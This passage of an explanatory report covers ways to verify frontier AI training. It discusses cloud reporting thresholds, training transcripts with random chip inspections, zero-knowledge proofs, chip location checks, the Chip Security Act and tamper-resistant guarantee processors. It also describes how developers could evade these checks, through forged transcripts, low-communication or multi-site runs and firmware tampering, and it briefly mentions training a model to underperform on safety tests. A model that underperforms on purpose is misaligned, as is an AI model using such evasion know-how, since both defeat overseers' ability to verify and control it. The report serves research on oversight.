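They accept false alarms, possibly many, in order to miss fewer training runs. They would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run below it would take three to four years. For 10^26 operations over three years, the limit is about 1,070 H100s running at peak speed. Any customer renting more than that could face inspection, whatever it was using the chips for. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that rents about 2,300 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. INF Tech would be over the limit, although Tan considers 2,300 chips orders of magnitude too few to train a new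 frontier model.

The method would find large customers fairly reliably, but inspectors would still have to work out which of them were training models. A better classifier at each provider would reduce that work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) builds and stress-tests a classifier for this purpose, using operational telemetry.

Seferis and Fist concede that their approach would fail if developers learned to train frontier models in parts that exchanged almost no data. They consider it unclear whether existing low-communication methods would work at that scale. Less extreme forms of training across sites are already common. Kryś and colleagues report that several AI labs use more than one data centre for a run, citing the difficulty of getting enough power in one place. Traffic between sites is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a developer has something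 to hide.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers also needs checking. The Japanese and Indonesian deals show that large clusters of advanced chips can be rented in several countries, all of which the reporting scheme would need to cover. The deals do not prove that the providers involved could host a frontier run.

### Privacy and conflicts of interest

Cloud companies promise customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to stop even the provider from looking at a customer's data. In response to privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues say that their scheme needs only high-level measurements of a small number of corporate customers, and that a provider could keep most records to itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They acknowledge that detailed hardware measurements might still reveal something about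 a customer's data.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry about US surveillance. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Tan lists the chance to gather intelligence on Chinese developers as an argument for leaving the cloud open to them. Customers who expect such monitoring may choose providers in other countries, and the scheme would then no longer cover their work. Heim and colleagues therefore want common international standards, and suggest that providers could report to an allied customer's own government instead of the US government.

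The proposal works best when the provider has no stake in the customer's success, but at the frontier, providers often have one. Google is both a cloud company and an AI developer. In 2024 Heim and colleagues also pointed to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic. Both partners gain from rapid progress and may be tempted to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, where necessary, limits on the partnerships. A register of chip sales would help a regulator check whether a provider had declared all its hardware.

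Some developers own their data centres and use no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would give them the same duties as a cloud company, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But the developer would then be keeping records on itself, and a regulator would again depend on the developer's own figures unless it could inspect the site or obtain measurements from equipment the developer did not control.

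## Training records that can be re-run or proved

Even a developer with its own data centre could keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat parts of a training run and compare the results. Such a record, called a training transcript, contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the model's parameters, or weights, saved at intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints.

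*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for using transcripts. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The plan is meant to let governments tell whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips to break agreed training rules, without inspectors seeing the developer's data or models.

### From the chip to the transcript

The scheme has five steps.

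1. **The chip saves a snapshot.** Each chip in a large run holds a portion of the weights, called a shard. At random moments the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the work and copies the shard to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and keeps it where the developer cannot change it.
2. **The developer keeps a transcript of every run.** At first it gives the verifier only hashes of the transcripts. These reveal nothing useful, but they stop the developer from rewriting a transcript later.
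3. **Inspectors pick chips at random.** They confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can visit the data centre, or the developer can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. **The two sides match each snapshot to a transcript.** They use a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. There they re-run samples of the transcript and check that this training would have produced the saved shard. They can then test the run against the rule, which might concern total compute, the kind of data, the share of reinforcement learning or the finished model's test scores.
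5. **Governments track the chips.** A directory lists the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards, so that a developer cannot keep some of its chips out of the sample.

A shard can identify a run because it contains millions or billions of values, which the data and settings determine almost completely. Shavit thinks it plausible, though he does not prove it, that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second legitimate-looking transcript that led to the same shard. A shard with no matching transcript would therefore point to an undeclared run. The drawback is that developers must keep transcripts of small runs too, because an inspector with a single shard cannot tell how large the run was.

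### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to open every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. If a share f of the chips took part in a violation, a random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

Probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips took part, inspectors need 299 checks for 95% confidence. They need 2,995 if 0.1% took part, and 59 if 5% did, as in the earlier example of a hidden run on 5,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips.

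The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used in a run and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet, so larger fleets still need more checks.

The formula assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the operator cannot predict or influence the draw, that every chip used in the violation holds evidence of it, and that inspectors recognise that evidence. It also treats draws as independent, which is slightly pessimistic because inspectors would not check the same chip twice.

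Shavit relaxes the assumption about evidence. Chips save snapshots at random, so a chip may have taken part and saved nothing. He replaces f with the product of two terms:

f = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−r × M))

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The first term is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs. The second term is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot during an inspection period of M days, if it saves r snapshots a day on average.

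A developer with 100,000 H100s that spread a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year would need 314 chips at peak speed, or 0.314% of its fleet. If the chips save a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspection period is 30 days, the second term is 95% and f is about 0.298%. Inspectors would then have to check 771 chips over the year for 90% confidence, the level Shavit used. The method suits rules about the largest models because smaller runs take more checks. With the same fleet, a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) would take 24,300 checks, and one of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would take 60.

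A snapshot from before a run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach about twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set H lower and carry out more inspections.

For a worldwide system he imagined ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere would then take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate would rise with more or faster chips, because a run of a fixed size would then need a smaller share of them.

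### What did not exist in 2023

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems, and several of its parts were missing.

No AI chip logged snapshots of weights. Doing so would require new firmware, and the chip would have to refuse any version the manufacturer had not signed. NVIDIA had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. But manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also accepted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, which is why he wanted inspectors to examine chips in person instead of relying on remote reports.

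The firmware would also have to identify what to save. Different programs keep the weights in different regions of memory, and a chip running a climate model has no weights. Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish neural-network training from other heavy computing. Until someone finds one, operators would need exemptions for some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they agreed to have monitored.

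For the exempted chips, a verifier could use operational telemetry instead of snapshots. Telemetry would be weaker evidence but would require no new firmware.

The chip directory did not exist either. Shavit thought it was achievable because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, but a consortium of governments would have to run it. The neutral clusters for re-running transcripts were also missing, and he expected that keeping them compatible with each developer's own machines would be hard.

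The most basic missing part was a reliable way to check a transcript.

### Re-running part of a training run

The starting point was proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for resolving disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model should have a transcript of the training that someone who only copied the finished weights would lack.

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between the two is below a small tolerance. Jia and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models.

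The method needs a tolerance because a re-run does not give exactly the same numbers, even when the training record is accurate. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each run. Other chip models and software versions divide the work differently. Each training step builds on the last, so the small differences grow.

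A tolerance loose enough for honest developers to pass also gives a false transcript more room to pass. The alternative is to make the software add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The order is much harder to control in one common way of splitting a model across chips. The available settings for it reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the paper proposes writing new software instead.

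Researchers soon showed that the early proof-of-learning schemes could be forged.

Governments would also face a better-equipped opponent than the one Jia and colleagues had in mind. A model thief has no true transcript and wants to use less compute than the original training did. A developer hiding a violation has the true transcript and might be willing to use twice the original compute to produce a false one. Shavit therefore defined a stricter goal, "proof-of-training-transcript". The procedure must nearly always accept a true transcript, take little computing to run, and make it impossible to produce a convincing false transcript without a very large amount of computing. He left finding such a procedure to future work.

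He suggested three defences. The rules could require every run to start from weights generated by a known random-number program, so that inspectors can regenerate them. Developers could also commit to the data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This works well for ordinary pre-training but badly for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run. Finally, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

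*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. A verifier can load a checkpoint and see whether the model does unusually well on the batches listed immediately before that checkpoint in the transcript. This takes only forward passes, so it requires less computation than repeating the training. In another test, the developer commits in advance to the seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. In the paper's experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of false transcripts, including every attack then known from work on proof-of-learning. These results are encouraging, but they are evidence about known attacks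 and do not provide the guarantee that Shavit's definition requires.

The amount of computation needed to check a run depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. A run of 300,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 3,000 segments. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 299 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the verifier has to repeat a tenth of the run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the same number of checks repeats only 1% of the run, but the developer must store 30,000 checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes about 810 gigabytes, so the total is around 24,000 terabytes, before counting the extra values that training software keeps for each parameter. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

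All these methods test a record that the developer wrote. Later proposals would recompute work from network traffic that the verifier has captured.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

To re-run a transcript, the verifier needs suitable chips and a secure way to handle the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove both needs. It shows mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, and reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond that fact.

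The developer's software produces the proof and the verifier's software checks it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main building blocks:

- **Commitment.** The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and data. It can no longer change them, but it can later prove facts about them.
- **Translation into equations.** The software rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations over whole numbers. Functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic go into a fixed table, and the proof shows that every value used appears there.
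- **Random challenges.** The verifier asks for values at random points that the developer could not have predicted. A false claim would have to agree with the true one at exactly those points, which is overwhelmingly unlikely.

Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. A technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of challenge and answer, so a billion terms (about 2^30) take 30 rounds. The verifier does very little computation. Most of it falls to the developer, who still has to process every term.

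AI chips are fast because they do approximate arithmetic on short numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers hundreds of bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. To prove one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processed the model one layer at a time.

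### What proofs cost at present

The best public measure of the current overhead of proofs comes from inference. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic staff built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

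On a single H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is just under 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Across the test runs, the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving of the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, explains that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On two sets of test text, that version's first choice of token differed from the normal model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

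Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it proves, for a model with 32 billion parameters. It is not zero-knowledge, and he calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits openly published models. He also puts Sable's time per parameter and token at 40 to 64 times less than that of zkLLM, a leading system from 2024, although Sable ran on a newer chip.

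Proofs of training are at a much earlier stage. In Xia and colleagues' survey, the largest proved training computation with a stated model size is a single fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. The system, VeriLoRA, covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the main weights fixed and trains a small add-on. One step took up to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 13-billion-parameter model with longer text, it took 327 seconds.

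| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Sable | Inference, without zero knowledge | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the inference time |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step |
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
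| zkLLMPoT | The test score of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes what such a proof could establish about a complete fine-tuning job. The proof would fail if the developer had used forbidden data, skipped an update or changed the settings. But this paper too covers only methods that train a small part of the model.

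Proving a frontier pre-training run is still far from practical. The hypothetical 6 × 10^24 FLOP run from earlier occupied 10,000 H100s for a little over 23 days. If proving took a thousand times as long as training, it would keep the same chips busy for about 64 years. At FlashProve's ratio of 72, it would take more than four and a half years. Neither ratio comes from pre-training, so these figures give only the order of magnitude.

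A developer can avoid the computation needed to prove a full training run by proving something about the finished model instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" for language models. In its scheme, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the committed model's score without revealing the weights. The computation required does not grow with the length of the training run. So far the researchers have timed the main operations separately, but have not published a timing for the complete procedure.

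This could support a rule about what a model can do, but not a compute threshold or a rule about training data.

### A projection for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors, from a policy institute and a university in Paris, argue that proofs of frontier training are achievable if they cover only part of the run. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months (mid-2029, counting from June 2026), compared with six to ten years for new verification chips.

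Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, of its starting weights and of a confidential description of the training procedure. During training, the chips compute fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer also keeps the full weights for the most recent steps. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.

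The auditor can then challenge any stored step. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and produces a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation match both the fingerprints and the declared procedure. Unlike FlashProve's proofs, this one would follow the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed. A running total could also show that the model had not passed a compute threshold.

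The developer produces all of these fingerprints and could in principle produce a consistent set for work that never took place. The design therefore also needs an independent device that records traffic between the servers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the overhead at 2% to 10% of the training cost, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that comes from performing the arithmetic in a fixed order. They say this is about five orders of magnitude below the usual estimate, a 500,000-fold overhead that they take from Baker and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one covers the developer's extra work during training but leaves out the cost of generating proofs when an auditor issues a challenge.

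The 36-month figure is also a projection. Nobody has built the system, the authors say that its target values are "not yet measured", and they list thirteen open problems. The first version would cover only dense pre-training, in which every parameter works on every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, all of which are common at the frontier. The authors treat these as later extensions. Until they are added, a developer could have a proof for the first stage of training but not for later stages.

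The computing resources needed for inference proofs have fallen fast enough that it would be rash to rule out proofs of training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, treats proof of which model is running as feasible with current methods, but lists assurance about training as a direction for future research.

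### The runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation described in the statement it proves. Shavit suggested that responsible companies could start publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledged that this would not prove they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models".

A proof may not show which chips did the work. In *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving commercial inference, the independent researcher Song (2026) states that his proofs show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU ran what. A verifier who wants to subtract a proved training run from an operator's total chip-hours therefore needs separate evidence of where and when it ran.

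Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s proves that it trained the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model exactly as declared, and the verifier confirms that the run used 10,000 of the chips for 23 days. The other 90,000 chips could have completed nine more runs of the same size in that time. Under Shavit's scheme, the verifier would look for those runs by checking snapshots from randomly chosen chips, which requires the logging firmware and the complete chip directory. Without them, the verifier would have to rely on telemetry to judge whether the other chips were idle, serving customers or training something else.

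## Chips that report or limit their own use

The logging firmware in Shavit's scheme is an example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several others, drawing on a workshop held in August 2024. Some would only give outsiders information, such as where a chip is or how much computing it has done. Others would let a chip work only with permission.

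### Keys, signatures and counters

Most of these proposals use some or all of the following parts:

- **A protected key.** The manufacturer fixes a secret number, the private key, into each chip. The chip can sign messages with it, but no software can read it out. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip.
- **Secure start-up.** When the chip powers on, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and it refuses to run anything else. Otherwise an owner could install firmware that signed false reports.
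- **Attestation.** This is a signed statement by the hardware about its identity or state. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it in a signed report that also identifies the chip and its firmware. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
- **Signed usage counts.** A counter that can only go up records the chip's operations. The chip signs one reading at the start of a period and another at the end, and the difference is the work done.
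- **Tamper evidence.** Seals or sensors leave a visible mark, or erase the key, if someone opens the device.

NVIDIA's H100 already has a key fixed at manufacture, secure start-up and attestation, according to Ansari. NVIDIA added these features for cloud customers who wanted to keep their data private from the cloud company. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that, as of April 2025, the features did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs.

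With reliable usage counts, a verifier would not have to estimate utilisation. If each of 10,000 chips reported a signed count of 6 × 10^20 operations, the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That total would not show whether the work was training or inference, or whether it went into one model or several. The operator's firmware tools can also access the H100's current counters, so signing their readings would add little assurance.

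### Locating a chip by the speed of light

The United States has no routine way to track export-controlled AI chips after they are sold. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 of them into China in 2024, perhaps a tenth of China's training capacity.

A chip with a protected key can give evidence of its location. Brass and Aarne analyse this in the most detail. Their method, which Ansari summarises, needs trusted reference servers at known sites.

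1. A server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.

Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can travel at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a maximum distance of 1,500 km.

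Network detours, congestion and slow signing all lengthen the round trip, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. An honest operator with a poor connection may therefore fail to prove where its chips are, but the delay won't make a distant chip appear to be inside the circle. With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My service.

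Export enforcement often needs only a chip's rough location. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, even on the cautious figure. Such a check would have been relevant to a case that El Español describes, in which American authorities arrested a man in October 2026 for allegedly sending China more than $300 million of GPU servers, using shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore. Ruling out the mainland is harder for chips in Taiwan, because Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast and a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds.

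*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, that a chip can be located to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be close by and the chip has to sign quickly. Each extra millisecond of signing time adds as much as 100 km to the measured distance.

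Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up and maintaining the system, with several dozen servers, would cost under $1 million over several years. They thought chips could soon run the checks in software.

The measurement locates the private key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. The verifier also needs a rule for chips that do not reply, since some will be switched off, broken or in a secure building with no internet connection. A chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet. A separate Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

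### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters show that their chips had not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision of the committee's text, which would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment.

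The definition is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The three main options are inspections, statements by companies and timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee's version of the bill does not force manufacturers to build in tracking or remote shutdown, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains. The sponsors nonetheless promote the bill as a location-verification law, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats that description. Existing security practices can count toward compliance, and the Commerce Secretary may waive some provisions to protect American competitiveness. Companies would also have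 to report suspected diversion of chips.

The law's effect will therefore depend heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits, unlike good nuclear inspections, need not be random or at short notice. Her criticism is fair, and Shavit's random checks also depend on surprise.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

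### What NVIDIA has opposed and built

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

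NVIDIA presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source, read-only program on their servers, which collects telemetry and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The tool supports the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but offers attestation only for the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid.

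On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, and NVIDIA said it would also continue to check chips at customers' sites.

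The announcement came three days before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate. Pressure had grown in November over the company's relationship with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that American prosecutors are investigating for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

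This is operational telemetry already used for a regulatory purpose, but nobody outside NVIDIA can yet judge how well it works. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not given a start date, explained how the location check works, or disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse. The program runs on the customer's servers and reports to NVIDIA, so the government would rely on both companies. Still, the requirement makes it difficult to argue that checking locations is infeasible.

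### A trusted processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would go much further. Petrie and colleagues wrote their plan for ARIA, a British government research agency, developing a concept by co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. They wanted a device that could act as a trusted inspector for rival states that would never agree on a human one.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt and sign it. A limit on training compute might work as follows:

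1. The parties agree on a rule, for example that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP unless it has passed certain tests. They load the rule into the guarantee processors as signed firmware.
2. During training, each guarantee processor records the work that its AI chip does on the model.
3. The processors exchange signed records, so that they can add up a run over thousands of chips without counting anything twice.
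4. They issue a signed receipt stating, for instance, that the model took less than the permitted amount. The receipt reveals neither the exact figure nor the code.
5. If the parties have chosen enforcement as well as reporting, the processors block any further training beyond the limit.

If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the private key, and the device could no longer sign receipts. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

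The same hardware could check a chip's location, run a safety test on a secret model, or restrict a model to approved devices. It could also support the claim that a given set of chips has never trained a model above the limit. That would answer the question about undeclared runs for those chips, which neither training transcripts nor proofs can do alone, but it would reveal nothing about chips outside the scheme.

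Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Safety tests pose a problem that better hardware would not solve, because a developer might train a model to do badly on them. Nobody knows how much passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip down. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

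The same was true of a simpler design by Petrie for off-switches inside the AI chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control an essential part of the chip and need a regularly renewed licence, a signed permission to keep working. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add protection against attack.

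A RAND report proposes a milder penalty, in which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with a similar mechanism, which lets customers pay to unlock features later, but it designed that system for ordinary buyers and not for hostile states.

### What is ready and what needs new silicon

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He calls a mechanism "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms most relevant here.

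| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Inspectors and legal access |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Firmware and reference servers |
| Attestation built on existing commercial features | Near-term | Further engineering |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D | Stronger physical protection |
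| Secure counts of operations | Requires R&D | New or adapted circuits |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | A new processor and enclosure |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | New circuits throughout the chip |
| Built-in limits on connections between chips | Speculative | New chips, and a limit that would still matter |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | A system of keys and an agreement on who holds them |

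Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of published work. Companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The "near-term" rating for location checks already looks cautious, because Fleet Intelligence became generally available a month later.

Training methods that need little communication have also made limits on connections between chips less promising. One proposal would cap communication at 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, to prevent anyone from assembling a large training cluster. The cap might now hinder ordinary scientific computing without stopping the large training runs it was meant to prevent.

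The earlier estimate that features needing new hardware would take five and a half to eight years to develop and widely adopt comes from Aarne and colleagues. If work had begun when Ansari wrote, the features would be in wide use some time between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari estimates that by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, chip-making could become too dispersed for governments to impose such features.

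He therefore advises governments to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume the hardware exists. The Chip Security Act's limit to techniques that are feasible at enactment is consistent with that advice, but it makes the law weaker.

### Tampering and security flaws

An owner who wants to defeat a chip's controls has unlimited time and physical access to the chip. According to the RAND report, the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in Intel's SGX, an older system for protecting software from a computer's owner. If a chip's cryptography becomes obsolete, the hardware may need replacing.

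Ansari replies that the controls do not have to be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, they only have to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the controls on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive, and inspectors could check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

This argument is persuasive for attacks that damage chips one at a time, but weaker for a firmware flaw, which could affect every chip of the same model and leave no visible trace. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because a single change at the factory could spread through a whole production run. Petrie and colleagues would publish the entire design for inspection, monitor the factories, and require regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, with the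 guarantee processor blocking any chip that missed one. These updates would repair flaws quickly, but whoever signed them would gain considerable power over the world's AI chips.

### Who controls the switch

The power to disable chips remotely is the main political objection to these mechanisms. Today it would belong mostly to the United States, where the leading chip designers are based. Other countries would be running hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces on hardware that a foreign government could shut down. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power over nuclear plants. An oppressive government could also use the controls on its own citizens, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could become tools of surveillance.

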